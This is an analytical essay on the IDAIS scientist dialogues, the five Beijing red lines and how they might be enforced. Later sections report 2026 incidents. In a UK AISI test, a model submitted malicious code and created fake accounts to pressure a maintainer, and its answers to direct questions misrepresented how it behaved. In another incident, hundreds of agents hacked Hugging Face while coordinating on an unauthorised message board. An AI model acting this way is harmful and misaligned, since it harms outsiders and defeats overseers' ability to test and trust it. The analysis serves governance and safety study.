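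The gain in balance has come with a narrower range of countries. Six people on the lists worked outside China, the United States, Canada and Britain. They were based in Singapore, Ireland, Germany and Switzerland, and at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development in Paris. Nobody was based in India, Japan, South Korea, Russia, Africa or Latin America. By contrast, three Japanese scientists signed the first Pugwash statement. The gap matters little for building trust between China and the West, which is mostly what IDAIS is concerned with, but it matters more when the signatories ask every government to accept common rules.

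Yao, Bengio, Russell, Hadfield, Gleave and Heide signed all four statements, as did Zhang if the directory is right about Venice. Hinton, Fu Ying, Xue Lan and Trager have signed every statement since Beijing. The share of signatories who had signed before rose from 11 of 24 in Beijing to 16 of 31 in Venice and 21 of 32 in Shanghai. Part of this rise is automatic, because each meeting leaves more former signatories to invite. Even so, the organisers have mostly chosen to deepen existing relationships instead of widening the network, one of the choices Guest and colleagues left open in their 2023 guide.

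Company staff are the main exception. Seven people on the lists worked mainly for companies, and only two of them signed more than once.

### What the signatories know

Physicists who had helped build the atomic bomb were central to early Pugwash. At least five of the scientists who met in Nova Scotia in 1957 had worked on the wartime project: Rotblat, Szilard, Rabinowitch, Victor Weisskopf and Mark Oliphant. Officials could not easily dismiss them as amateurs when they described what a bomb would do.

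However, their inside knowledge came from work they had done more than a decade earlier, before the hydrogen bomb existed, and Rotblat had left the project in 1944. His finding about the Bikini bomb was based on measurements that any well-trained outsider could have studied. But the basic physics had not changed, so what he had learned during the war still helped him interpret the data.

Hinton and Bengio have comparable standing in AI. They did much of the early work on neural networks, the method behind today's systems. Russell co-wrote the field's standard textbook. But knowledge of AI goes out of date much faster than knowledge of bombs did. The strongest systems now come from companies, which test and use new models internally before releasing them. A professor can study a model after its release, and more closely if the company lets people download it, but usually cannot examine models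 that the company is still training or keeps for its own use. A new danger would appear first in those models.

Some signatories do work inside such companies. The seven company people are:

- Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu, and Tang Jie, its chief scientist
- Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok
- Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Shanghai developer StepFun
- Tian Tian, chief executive of RealAI, a Chinese company that specialises in AI security
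- Tian Suning, an investor who chairs the software company AsiaInfo
- Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models

Five of these seven people work for companies that build large models, and four of the five are Chinese. Bowman, who signed in Venice and Shanghai, is the only employee of a leading Western developer. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, also advises Elon Musk's company xAI. The four lists include nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, or the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

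Bowman presumably knows a good deal about Anthropic's unreleased models. It is less clear how much he can tell a room that includes Chinese competitors, given AI companies' confidentiality rules. Veterans of the bomb project faced the same difficulty under secrecy laws. In both cases, insiders can share judgement more freely than facts. They can say whether a proposed test would work, or whether a danger that worries outsiders seems realistic, without revealing how their employer's newest system performs.

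### Whether they can bind companies

People sign IDAIS statements in their own names, so their signatures do not bind their employers. The statements make demands of companies, and signatories differ in how much they can do to meet them. Zhang Peng can change how Zhipu tests its models. Bowman can argue for a change at Anthropic but cannot order one, and a professor at Toronto can do neither. The Ditchley statement asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, but none of its 19 signatories had a main post at a developer.

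Pugwash participants could not make commitments about nuclear weapons, because governments owned them. Organisers of AI dialogues can invite people who are able to commit their own organisations on the spot, but IDAIS has invited few such people from the West.

Zhang Peng also signed the October 2025 public call to prohibit the development of AI far beyond human ability until it is safe. He was the only chief executive to do so among the eight AI companies covered in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025). Six staff members at Anthropic, four at OpenAI and five at Google DeepMind had signed, but none of their leaders had. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had no signatories.

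Yet leaders of American companies do sign some warnings about AI. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence from 2023 that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By late July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The three companies also join meetings that include Chinese institutions. According to Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), staff of all three took part in the same scientific exchange as Hu Naying of CAICT.

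So the AI companies' absence from IDAIS probably has a more specific cause. IDAIS may not have invited them, or they may have disliked its proposals to require registration of models and reserve a fixed share of research budgets for safety. Keeping them at a distance has some merit. SAIF accepts no money from corporate AI laboratories, and a statement on how to regulate companies would lose credibility if those companies had helped write it. The drawback is that the signatories then have to persuade the companies from outside.

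The Chinese participants have another route to companies through CAICT. Wang Miao (2025), in *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布*, reports that CAICT and its partners presented safety commitments for Chinese AI companies in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, the day after the IDAIS meeting there ended. CAICT runs the secretariat of the industry alliance behind the commitments and plans to work with the signatory companies on disclosure and testing. Wei Kai and Hu Naying hold posts at both CAICT and the alliance. They cannot bind companies by signing an IDAIS statement, but their daily work is to get companies to carry out promises of this type. No Western signatory from the first four meetings has a comparable job.

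### The missing sceptics

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for their work on neural networks and was for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, is on none of the four lists. He has long dismissed the fear that AI will escape human control. Researchers who think that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, such as discrimination by automated systems, are also hard to find on the lists. IDAIS does not say whom it invites, so LeCun may have been invited and declined. But the overall pattern is unlikely to be an accident, since the Safe AI Forum (SAIF) states in *Our mission* that its purpose is to reduce catastrophic risks from AI.

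Many participants had taken a public position before they signed an IDAIS statement. Hinton, Bengio and Song had endorsed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. Xue Lan, Hadfield, Song, Ya-Qin Zhang and Gao Qiqi co-wrote a 2024 paper on extreme AI risks, according to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*. Gao signed his first IDAIS statement a year later.

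Part of the consensus therefore existed before anyone arrived. The Ditchley signatories declared that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". If organisers gather twenty people who already believe this, their signatures don't show how common the belief is among AI scientists. Yet the headlines suggest broader agreement. IDAIS announced the Venice result as the view of "Western and Chinese scientists", without indicating that they had been chosen from one side of a dispute.

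The argument for leaving out people who doubt the danger is that a working meeting needs a shared premise. Participants who have two or three days to decide how to test for a danger cannot spend them debating whether it exists. The AI summit that France hosted in Paris in February 2025 offers some support. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* recounts how the opening address told delegates that existential risk was science fiction. Organisations hurriedly moved their presentations on security threats and company safety frameworks to hotels around the city, and a major scientific report on AI safety was discussed in a back room. But Paris was a large government event with many other aims, so it is weak evidence about how one or two polite sceptics would affect a meeting of thirty people.

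Everyone who came to Pugwash also agreed that a nuclear war would be a disaster, even if they disagreed fiercely about test bans or disarmament. The organisers did not have to select for that belief, because hardly any physicist doubted it after Hiroshima. In AI, scientists with equally good credentials disagree about whether the technology could cause a disaster. IDAIS has to select for that belief through its invitations, so its statements carry less weight when a government asks what the field as a whole believes.

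The criticism applies less to the rest of each statement. People who agree that AI could be catastrophic can still disagree about whether governments should require registration of powerful models, or whether developers should have to prove to a regulator that a system is safe. Participants from rival countries could easily have split over such measures, so their agreement is informative. The way participants were chosen explains why they were worried, but it explains much less about why Chinese and American participants wanted similar remedies, although some may have been invited partly because they were sympathetic to regulation.

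Bodies with a wider membership provide a partial check. Yao, Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) alongside many researchers from outside the dialogues, and its reviewers included the Ada Lovelace Institute in London and the African Centre for Technology Studies. In October 2026, after AI models had broken out of test environments and compromised other organisations' systems, 420 scientists signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). They asked developers to keep models capable of cyberattacks off the internet by default, and proposed an international body to standardise safety practices and record failures. Fifteen months earlier, the Shanghai signatories had asked for an international body to coordinate standards. The letter's signatories selected themselves, so it is not a survey of the profession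 either, but it does show that support for such a body extends well beyond the IDAIS guest list. Its argument does not depend on any belief about extinction.

On balance, the organisers were right to choose people who take the danger seriously for the technical sessions, but wrong to present the result as if it came from scientists in general. They could easily correct this by inviting people who reject the idea of runaway AI to a meeting on biological misuse, the second subject in London. LeCun is willing to sign warnings about specific misuse, and The Decoder lists him among the signatories of an open letter against the use of AI-designed proteins in biological weapons. Those invited would not have to sign the meeting's final text.

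## The five red lines agreed in Beijing in 2024

At the second IDAIS meeting, in March 2024, Chinese and Western participants signed a list of five things that no AI system should do, or even be able to do, whatever the benefits. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) presents these red lines as "an international coordination mechanism". Rivals who cannot agree on how to regulate AI in general may still agree on a few outcomes that neither wants. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* (2024) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, one of the signatories, as describing "remarkable agreement" about the lines.

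FAR.AI's press release, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), names the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence as partner for the meeting and summarizes the lines as a ban on developing certain systems. But in the statement itself, three of the lines limit what a system can do, one limits its actions, and one mainly limits its effect on what people can do.

### What each line forbids

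Whether a red line concerns a capability, an action or an effect on people determines when anyone can detect a breach. Testers can look for a capability before a company releases a model. They can observe an action only when the system takes it, in a simulation or in the world, and they need human participants to measure an effect on people.

Under the line on autonomous replication or improvement, no system may be able to make copies of itself or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". The ban extends to creating new systems of similar or greater ability, so the line covers a model that trains its successor even if the model itself stays the same. To test for copying, an evaluator could put a model in a sealed network without the passwords it would need and see whether it gets a working copy to run on another machine. To test for improvement, the evaluator could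 have the model build a better model without human help and compare the two.

The red line on power seeking is one sentence: "No AI system should take actions to unduly increase its power and influence." It limits actions, so a system that could seize power but never tries to does not cross it. Whether an action crosses the line depends on the word "unduly", which the signatories do not define. An evaluator could give an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, more access than its task requires and count how often it acquires money, accounts or permissions it does not need. But someone would first have to decide what the task requires, and reasonable people would disagree about that for an open-ended task such as running a business.

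The weapons line forbids systems that "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". The natural way to measure this is a controlled trial in which one group works on a harmless stand-in for a weapons problem with the model, a similar group works without it, and the evaluator compares how far they get. The line sets no threshold for "substantially", and the result depends on who takes part. *AI red lines* (World Economic Forum, 2025), by Stuart Russell and eight other contributors, concedes that a ban on such advice is hard to define because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and background knowledge. A textbook explanation may help a novice a great deal but not help an expert at all. The Beijing wording covers help with designing a weapon but does not mention help with producing one. A further clause forbids AI systems from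 violating the biological or chemical weapons convention, but those treaties bind states, so it is unclear how software could violate them.

The signatories defined the cyberattack capability by the damage it could do. They agreed that no system should be capable of "autonomously" carrying out cyberattacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". Evaluators can run attacks against a simulated network and estimate the financial losses the same attacks would cause on a real one. They also need a definition of "serious", since a loss that ruins a small firm is trivial for a bank. The word "autonomously" excludes attacks that a person directs with AI help, which were the main cyber threat discussed at the London meeting two years later.

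Under the deception line, a system must not be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross any of the other four lines. The signatories were concerned with deception that would defeat testing. The other lines rely on tests, and if a model can hide its abilities, a good result in a test for cyberattacks or self-copying does not show that it lacks them. A general ban on deception would have been too broad, because models play characters in stories and bluff in games when users ask them to.

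The deception line inherits the vagueness of the others, since nobody can misjudge how close a system is to "undue" power until someone defines the term. The word "consistently" is also undefined. One successful deception is presumably not a breach, but the signatories do not say how many would be. They also do not require intent, so a model that misleads its testers through a quirk of its training could cross the line as easily as one that deliberately deceives them.

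A breach is also awkward to measure, because a fully successful deception would leave no trace in ordinary test results. Evaluators would need another way to know the truth. For example, one team could prepare models whose abilities it knows, and a second team could assess them blind. The share of wrong verdicts caused by the models' own behaviour would then be a usable measure.

### How the signatories wanted to enforce the lines

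The enforcement plan starts with national governments, which would immediately require developers to register AI models and training runs above a threshold of computing power or capability. A training run is the process, often months long, of building a model from large amounts of data. Registration would let governments know which advanced systems exist on their territory and give them ways to stop the distribution and operation of dangerous ones.

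The signatories did not say where to set the threshold. A threshold based on computing power is easier to use, since a company can state the amount as a number before training begins. Capability is closer to what the red lines are about, but nobody knows it for certain until the model exists.

Next, national regulators would adopt the same requirements, and an international audit would check whether each country's rules met the common standard. Countries that failed would lose access to global markets. Because the audit would assess governments, even careful companies in a badly regulated country would lose their foreign customers. This would give governments a commercial reason to regulate, which a declaration alone cannot provide.

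The threat of exclusion from the world market for AI would work best against small countries. It would be hard to exclude the United States or China, which produce the strongest models. The threat also would not affect systems that a company never sells, such as a model used only to build the next one. Self-improvement is most likely to begin in laboratories that use models this way, and for that case the plan relies on the registration of training runs.

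The most demanding part of the plan puts the burden of proof on developers, who would have to "convincingly demonstrate" through rigorous experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems will not cross the lines. Bengio and Russell had already taken this position when they published the Ditchley statement. CHAI's press release quotes Bengio asking developers to "demonstrate the safety of their approach before training and deploying" AI systems. Russell added that developers who could not do so must not build or deploy them.

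The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is poor, because a system whose safety is uncertain can be used if critics have to prove danger, but not if developers have to prove safety. A developer who must make the case before training has no finished model to test, so has to argue from smaller models and from the design. Russell and his co-authors at the World Economic Forum suggest a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They call formal proof the gold standard for software but accept that other approaches are possible.

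Two reviews from 2026 illustrate how this might work. In both, METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests advanced AI models, examined what Anthropic had written about the risks of automating its own research. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, and objected to the general argument and to the sample size and framing of a survey about model use. The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was more favourable. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

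So a competent outsider can tell a strong safety argument from a weak one, and can change its verdict when the argument improves. But METR has no regulatory power and works with the access that a company grants. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the second review. A developer that fails to persuade METR gets an unfavourable review but can keep using its models, whereas under the Beijing plan it would have had to stop.

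As at Ditchley, the signatories asked developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. This is the only number in the statement. An auditor would need a definition of safety research to check the spending. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could reach a third by relabelling some of its ordinary product work.

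### A laboratory where AI writes most of the code

In late 2026, leading companies were closer to the self-improvement line than to the other four. It is unclear whether a laboratory has crossed that line if AI writes most of the code for its next model and people approve the steps.

Anthropic comes close to this description. According to its publication *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Staff still set the goals but no longer need to supply the method. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company warns that this overstates the gain in productivity. Human review has become a bottleneck, and Claude now checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws.

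The best outside evidence on how much this speeds up the work is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025 and the range of uncertainty as about 1.3 to 3 times. The team tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

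The estimate has weaknesses. It falls to 1.4 times when the calculation includes models from other laboratories, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders can read METR's main conclusions but cannot check much of the reasoning behind them.

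METR measured speed, but the Beijing red line concerns human consent and help, so even a perfect estimate would not settle the question. A laboratory could double its pace while people approved and understood every change, and a system could improve itself slowly without anyone knowing. The answer depends on the phrase "explicit human approval and assistance", which can be read in two ways.

| What the system still needs from people in order to improve itself | Verdict if it must need both | Verdict if needing one is enough |
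|---|---|---|
| Approval and assistance | Within the line | Within the line |
| Approval only | Crossed | Within the line |
| Assistance only | Crossed | Within the line |
| Neither | Crossed | Crossed |

The stricter reading, which requires both approval and assistance, is the more natural one, just as a rule that nobody may board a plane without a ticket and a passport means that a passenger needs both. Assistance is likely to disappear first. A company can go on approving things however capable its models become, because approval takes only a signature. But people can assist only while the models still lack something, and each better model may lack less. If an AI system designed, trained and tested its successor alone, the company would have crossed the red line even if a director had approved every stage.

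Anthropic's experiments suggest that people still contributed to AI research in the spring of 2026. In April the company published a project in which Claude-powered agents worked on the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed roughly 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and the best expected result in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 combined working hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and decided how to score the answers, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

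Anthropic also tested its models' judgement, using moments from real research sessions. Its best model proposed a better next step 64 per cent of the time when the researcher had taken a wrong turn, but the models improved on researchers' strong moves only about 20 per cent of the time. Both tests relied on another AI model as the judge, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution, but the results suggest that Anthropic still needs its human researchers.

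A rough calculation in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points the same way. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. AI progress comes from better methods and more computing power. If overall progress is twice as fast as before but computing power is growing no faster, methods must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times. Better methods depend on researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of the speed-up in methods, or four to nine times. Cotra estimates about ten times, because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve.

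The calculated tenfold speed-up describes how much more human researchers get done with the models. It does not show what the models would achieve without them. The laboratory therefore probably still meets the red line's condition on human assistance.

Approval is harder to judge. The signatories do not say whether a person must approve each change, each experiment or only the project as a whole. An automated reviewer cannot give human approval, though it may review code well. Anthropic calculates that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. As the volume of code grows, staff will be tempted to approve whatever the reviewer lets through. Their approval would still be explicit, but they may not know what the change does.

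The words "able to" also make compliance hard to verify, because it then depends on what would happen if staff refused permission, and a record of past approvals cannot show that. The outcome would depend on who holds the passwords, who can start a training run, and whether the model could get around those controls. To find out, the laboratory would have to refuse permission in a controlled trial and watch what the system does.

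The statement does not define approval, which makes it hard to judge whether the laboratory has crossed the line. In late 2026 it probably has not, because its models still need human judgement and its staff still control the major steps. A regulator who required a person to understand every change could reasonably find a breach, and METR's finding of a doubled pace is compatible with either view.

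People use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in different ways, so it does not help to decide such cases. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. The article explains the term as AI systems helping scientists to design, train and debug their successors, which the Beijing red line allows. Anthropic uses the term for a system that develops its successor fully autonomously, which the red line forbids. Anthropic wrote that it had not reached that point.

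### The cyber and deception lines in 2026

Two incidents in 2026 tested the cyber line. In the first, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a hacking exercise. The goal was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards Anthropic uses on its generally released models were off.

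In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) calls this a serious incident but says it caused no real-world harm.

Nobody had told the model to attack these people, so it acted autonomously in the relevant sense. It did not cause serious losses, but the line limits what a system is able to do, and one failed attack does not prove that the next would fail. To decide whether the model crossed the line, a regulator would have to estimate how much damage the malicious code could have done if the maintainer had accepted it. The regulator would also have to decide whether the line applies to the bare model or to the product with its safeguards on, because the statement does not specify which, and many models could pass with safeguards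 but fail without them.

In the second incident, OpenAI's agents successfully hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, over several days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had coordinated on a shared message board that nobody had authorised. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that roughly 700 agents took part. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another, but together they could pursue goals that none could have achieved alone.

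This is a much stronger candidate for a breach, but the wording is still open to dispute. Whether the losses were "serious" depends on a threshold that the signatories never set, and on whether the cost of investigating and repairing the damage counts. The red line also refers to a single "AI system", so if each agent is a system, perhaps none of them was able to carry out the attack alone. Counting the whole group as one system would be more sensible, but a company's lawyers could argue otherwise.

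The list Russell helped write for the World Economic Forum a year after Beijing avoids most of these problems. It forbids AI systems to break into computer systems without authorisation and sets no minimum loss. Under that wording, the attack on Hugging Face broke the rule as soon as the agents got in. The rule also covers trivial intrusions that hardly count as crossing a global red line, but this drawback is worth accepting because two rival governments have to apply the rule in the same way.

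The British incident is also relevant to the red line on deception. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how the investigators replayed the exercise in simulations. In its written reasoning, the model often concluded on invalid grounds that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The investigators found similar results in models from other companies.

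An official who relied on the model's answers would have underestimated how likely it was to attack, which is the kind of misunderstanding the red line describes. The pattern was frequent, and the red line does not require an intention to deceive. However, the investigators compared the answers with the model's behaviour and soon found the mismatch. The evidence falls short of a breach, but it shows how one could occur without any plan to mislead. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications could make models harder to monitor.

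### The charge of vagueness

The Beijing lines fail a standard that Russell, one of their conveners, helped to set. He and his co-authors at the World Economic Forum, who mention the Beijing statement as a similar idea, want red lines to forbid behaviour that is well defined, measurable and obviously unacceptable, and to apply in the same way everywhere. The Beijing lines do forbid obviously unacceptable behaviour, since hardly anyone defends an AI system that helps to design nerve gas. But they are poorly defined and hard to measure, which makes them hard to apply consistently. Two honest regulators can test the same model and disagree about whether it "substantially" helps a weapon designer.

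Such disagreement would especially harm the enforcement plan, under which a country would be excluded from markets if an international audit found that its rules did not meet a common standard. With the terms undefined, American officials could find that Chinese rules fall short, Chinese officials could find the reverse, and each side would suspect the other of protecting its own companies.

In the statement, the signatories called the red lines a "non-exhaustive list", promised to build on it at later meetings, and asked for methods to "operationalize" the lines, meaning to make them testable. They had agreed the text on the first day of a two-day meeting. Demanding exact numbers would probably have prevented any agreement, and numbers from early 2024 would have become outdated.

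Calling the list "non-exhaustive" answers the complaint that something is missing, but not the complaint that the red lines are imprecise. Zeng Yi, who signed the statement, has a complaint of the first kind. His *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI* distinguishes red lines for AI from red lines for humans and includes the rule "No Giving Up of Meaningful and Sufficient Human Control", which only people could break. Adding this rule would make the list longer but no easier to enforce.

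The promise of later definitions is a better answer, but it had a deadline, because the signatories wanted the methods ready before there was "a meaningful risk" that a system would cross the lines. After the incidents of 2026, it is hard to argue that this risk is still in the future for cyberattacks. Testing is not keeping up either. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR study, adds in its full title that these capabilities, which are the ones that matter for self-improvement, "are getting harder to measure". In 2025 the Shanghai signatories asked for "verifiable" red lines and a much larger group issued a Global Call for AI Red Lines, so the need for testable lines was clear well before the deadline passed.

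Laws are full of loose words such as "reasonable" and "undue", which work because courts decide what they mean case by case until people can predict the outcome. A body that settled disputes about the meaning of the red lines could have made their loose wording workable too. The Beijing plan provides for regulators, auditors and international institutions, but does not specify who would settle such disputes.

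Arms control treaties, by contrast, limited things that inspectors could count. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors had to establish only whether a missile existed and how far it could fly, not whether it was unduly threatening. Anthropic cites this treaty as evidence that countries can learn to verify limits on a complex technology. It adds that such arrangements took decades to build, and that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and use inputs with many other purposes.

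When a limit is a number, people can still disagree about whether it has been crossed, but they are at least trying to measure the same thing. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and American experts disagreed for years about how to estimate the size of Soviet explosions from seismic waves. Anthropic has had a similar difficulty with a threshold in its safety policy. As Cotra explains, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In a securities filing in early November 2026, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Later that week, Cotra concluded from METR's report that the company had already crossed it, though METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times includes values on both sides of the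 limit.

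## What the other four statements ask for

The Ditchley statement of October 2023, which IDAIS lists as "Oxford", asked governments to define red lines but did not propose any. The Beijing statement proposed five. The Venice statement focused on enforcement, and the Shanghai statement asked for red lines that outsiders could verify. The London statement dropped the term and discussed cyberattacks and biological misuse instead.

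### Ditchley 2023: registration, proof and shutdown

The Ditchley signatories published their statement the day before the British AI Safety Summit opened, when few governments had binding rules for advanced models. They first proposed ways for governments to see how AI was being developed and used, as the Beijing signatories later did. Under the text CHAI released, developers would have to register the creation, sale or use of any model above a capability threshold, including open-source copies and altered versions. Governments would also monitor large data centres and track AI incidents.

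Independent auditors would check each leading developer's information security and the safety of its models. Developers would give the authorities their risk assessments and predictions of how their systems would behave in outside tests and after release. The predictions would be useful because a company that has written down what it expects cannot easily explain away a surprise, and a run of failed predictions would show a regulator that the company does not understand its own product. The Venice and London signatories did not repeat the request for predictions.

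The toughest demand is that governments be able to order the "immediate termination" of a system that crosses a red line, including all copies. They could do this with a model that runs only in its developer's data centre, but hardly with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters the developer publishes for anyone to download, because nobody knows where all the copies are. The London signatories acknowledged this two and a half years later, when they called such releases "irreversible". Only prevention can work for open models, and the Ditchley text provides for it by asking developers of the most advanced systems to satisfy regulators during training as well as before release.

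The Chinese version is firmer than the English. The English says developers "should demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems will not cross the lines, while the Chinese says they must prove it to obtain the regulator's approval, which amounts to a licence. The Chinese also says that AI will pose an existential risk in the coming decades, where the English says it "may".

The international recommendations were for a "coordination process" and a global network of research and governance institutions, but they did not describe the members or powers of either.

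### Venice 2024: from thresholds to monitoring

The organisers intended the Venice meeting to find ways of enforcing the Beijing red lines, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. The meeting produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). Of the four statements, it gives the most detail on how governments should supervise developers. It proposes agreements on emergencies, a framework for proving that models are safe, and global research funds.

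To prepare for emergencies, each state would set up an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents. These authorities would meet in an international body, which would make sure that every member adopted model registration, disclosure, and tripwires as basic measures. The signatories do not define a tripwire, but the word suggests a warning sign, agreed in advance, that sets off a response. The authorities would also write a global contingency plan. States should take these steps whatever they believe about the pace of AI, so people who expect dangerous systems next year can support the same measures as people who expect them in thirty years.

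The safety assurance framework has more parts, which the red line on cyberattacks can illustrate. Scientists and governments would first agree on what the line means. They would then set an early-warning threshold below it, a level of capability at which a model may be close to crossing the line. The statement gives no examples, but the threshold might be the ability to break into a small simulated company network without human help. Developers would test their models regularly, and outside auditors with access to staff, systems and records would check the developers' claims before release. If a model could break into the network, its developer would have to write a safety case. Otherwise, the model would need only limited testing.

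This arrangement saves effort on harmless models and gives everyone time to react to dangerous ones. It works only if the threshold is far enough below the red line that a model can't cross both between two rounds of tests. The right distance therefore depends on how fast capabilities grow and how often developers test, and the signatories specify neither.

They require a safety case because tests give only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model. Tests can reveal dangerous behaviour but cannot prove that a model will never behave dangerously, so the developer has to explain why the design is safe. For sufficiently advanced systems, the developer also has to describe its organisation, including staff incentives and who is accountable. Even an excellent technical argument is worth less if the people who notice a problem cannot delay a release.

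The signatories wrote that states "should" mandate tests and audits, but only that they "could" require independent experts to approve a safety case. The text is also inconsistent about when the safety case is needed. The summary places it before deployment, while a later passage mentions approval before "further training or deployment". For a model that a company trains and uses only in-house, the wording determines whether anyone outside the company has to approve it.

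Monitoring continues after release because AI systems will interact with users and one another in ways that no laboratory test can fully predict. States would keep central databases of incidents, and organisations would report when they build AI into critical systems. Automatic checks would run alongside the model to test whether the safety case, the argument that justified its release, still holds. For example, if the safety case assumes that the model has no internet access, a program could verify that this is still true and shut the model down if it is not.

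Both sides already had the idea of early warnings. The signatories say they are building on "responsible scaling policies", the voluntary safety rules of some Western developers. In China, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory had suggested yellow warning lines below red lines in July 2024, two months before Venice, according to the *Special Edition* by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation. Concordia AI later helped the laboratory write a risk framework with red lines and early-warning indicators in seven areas, from cyberattacks to collusion between AI systems. A companion report describes tests of 18 models against them, so developers can apply such thresholds without waiting for a treaty.

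The third proposal, for research funds, has two versions. In the text that Gardels published, the funds should eventually reach a third of AI research and development. In the copy in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, the target is only "a significant fraction" of global spending. The definitions of a safety case differ too. Gardels's version requires a transparent demonstration that the probability of harm is low, and AGORA's requires a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community. One of the texts is presumably an earlier draft. If AGORA's came later, the drafters removed the statement's only figure before reaching consensus.

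### Verification and the sealed seismic stations

These measures depend on developers and governments telling the truth. The Venice signatories therefore want part of the money spent on research into verification methods. These would have to protect secrets, because no company will hand its model to a rival country to prove that the model is safe. States would first use the methods at home, to confirm that a developer's test results are genuine and that the promised safeguards are in place. Later they might check each other's claims, including declarations of large training runs.

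IDAIS names audits, software and hardware as possible tools but does not specify their design. Auditors could repeat a developer's tests, though only on models they know about. Audit trails, software records of what a computer has done, could reveal work the developer had not mentioned. Mechanisms built into AI chips might record how much computing a data centre has used and so expose an undeclared training run. But each country would distrust hardware the other had designed. The signatories seem to have anticipated this, since they want international teams to develop the methods and try to break them.

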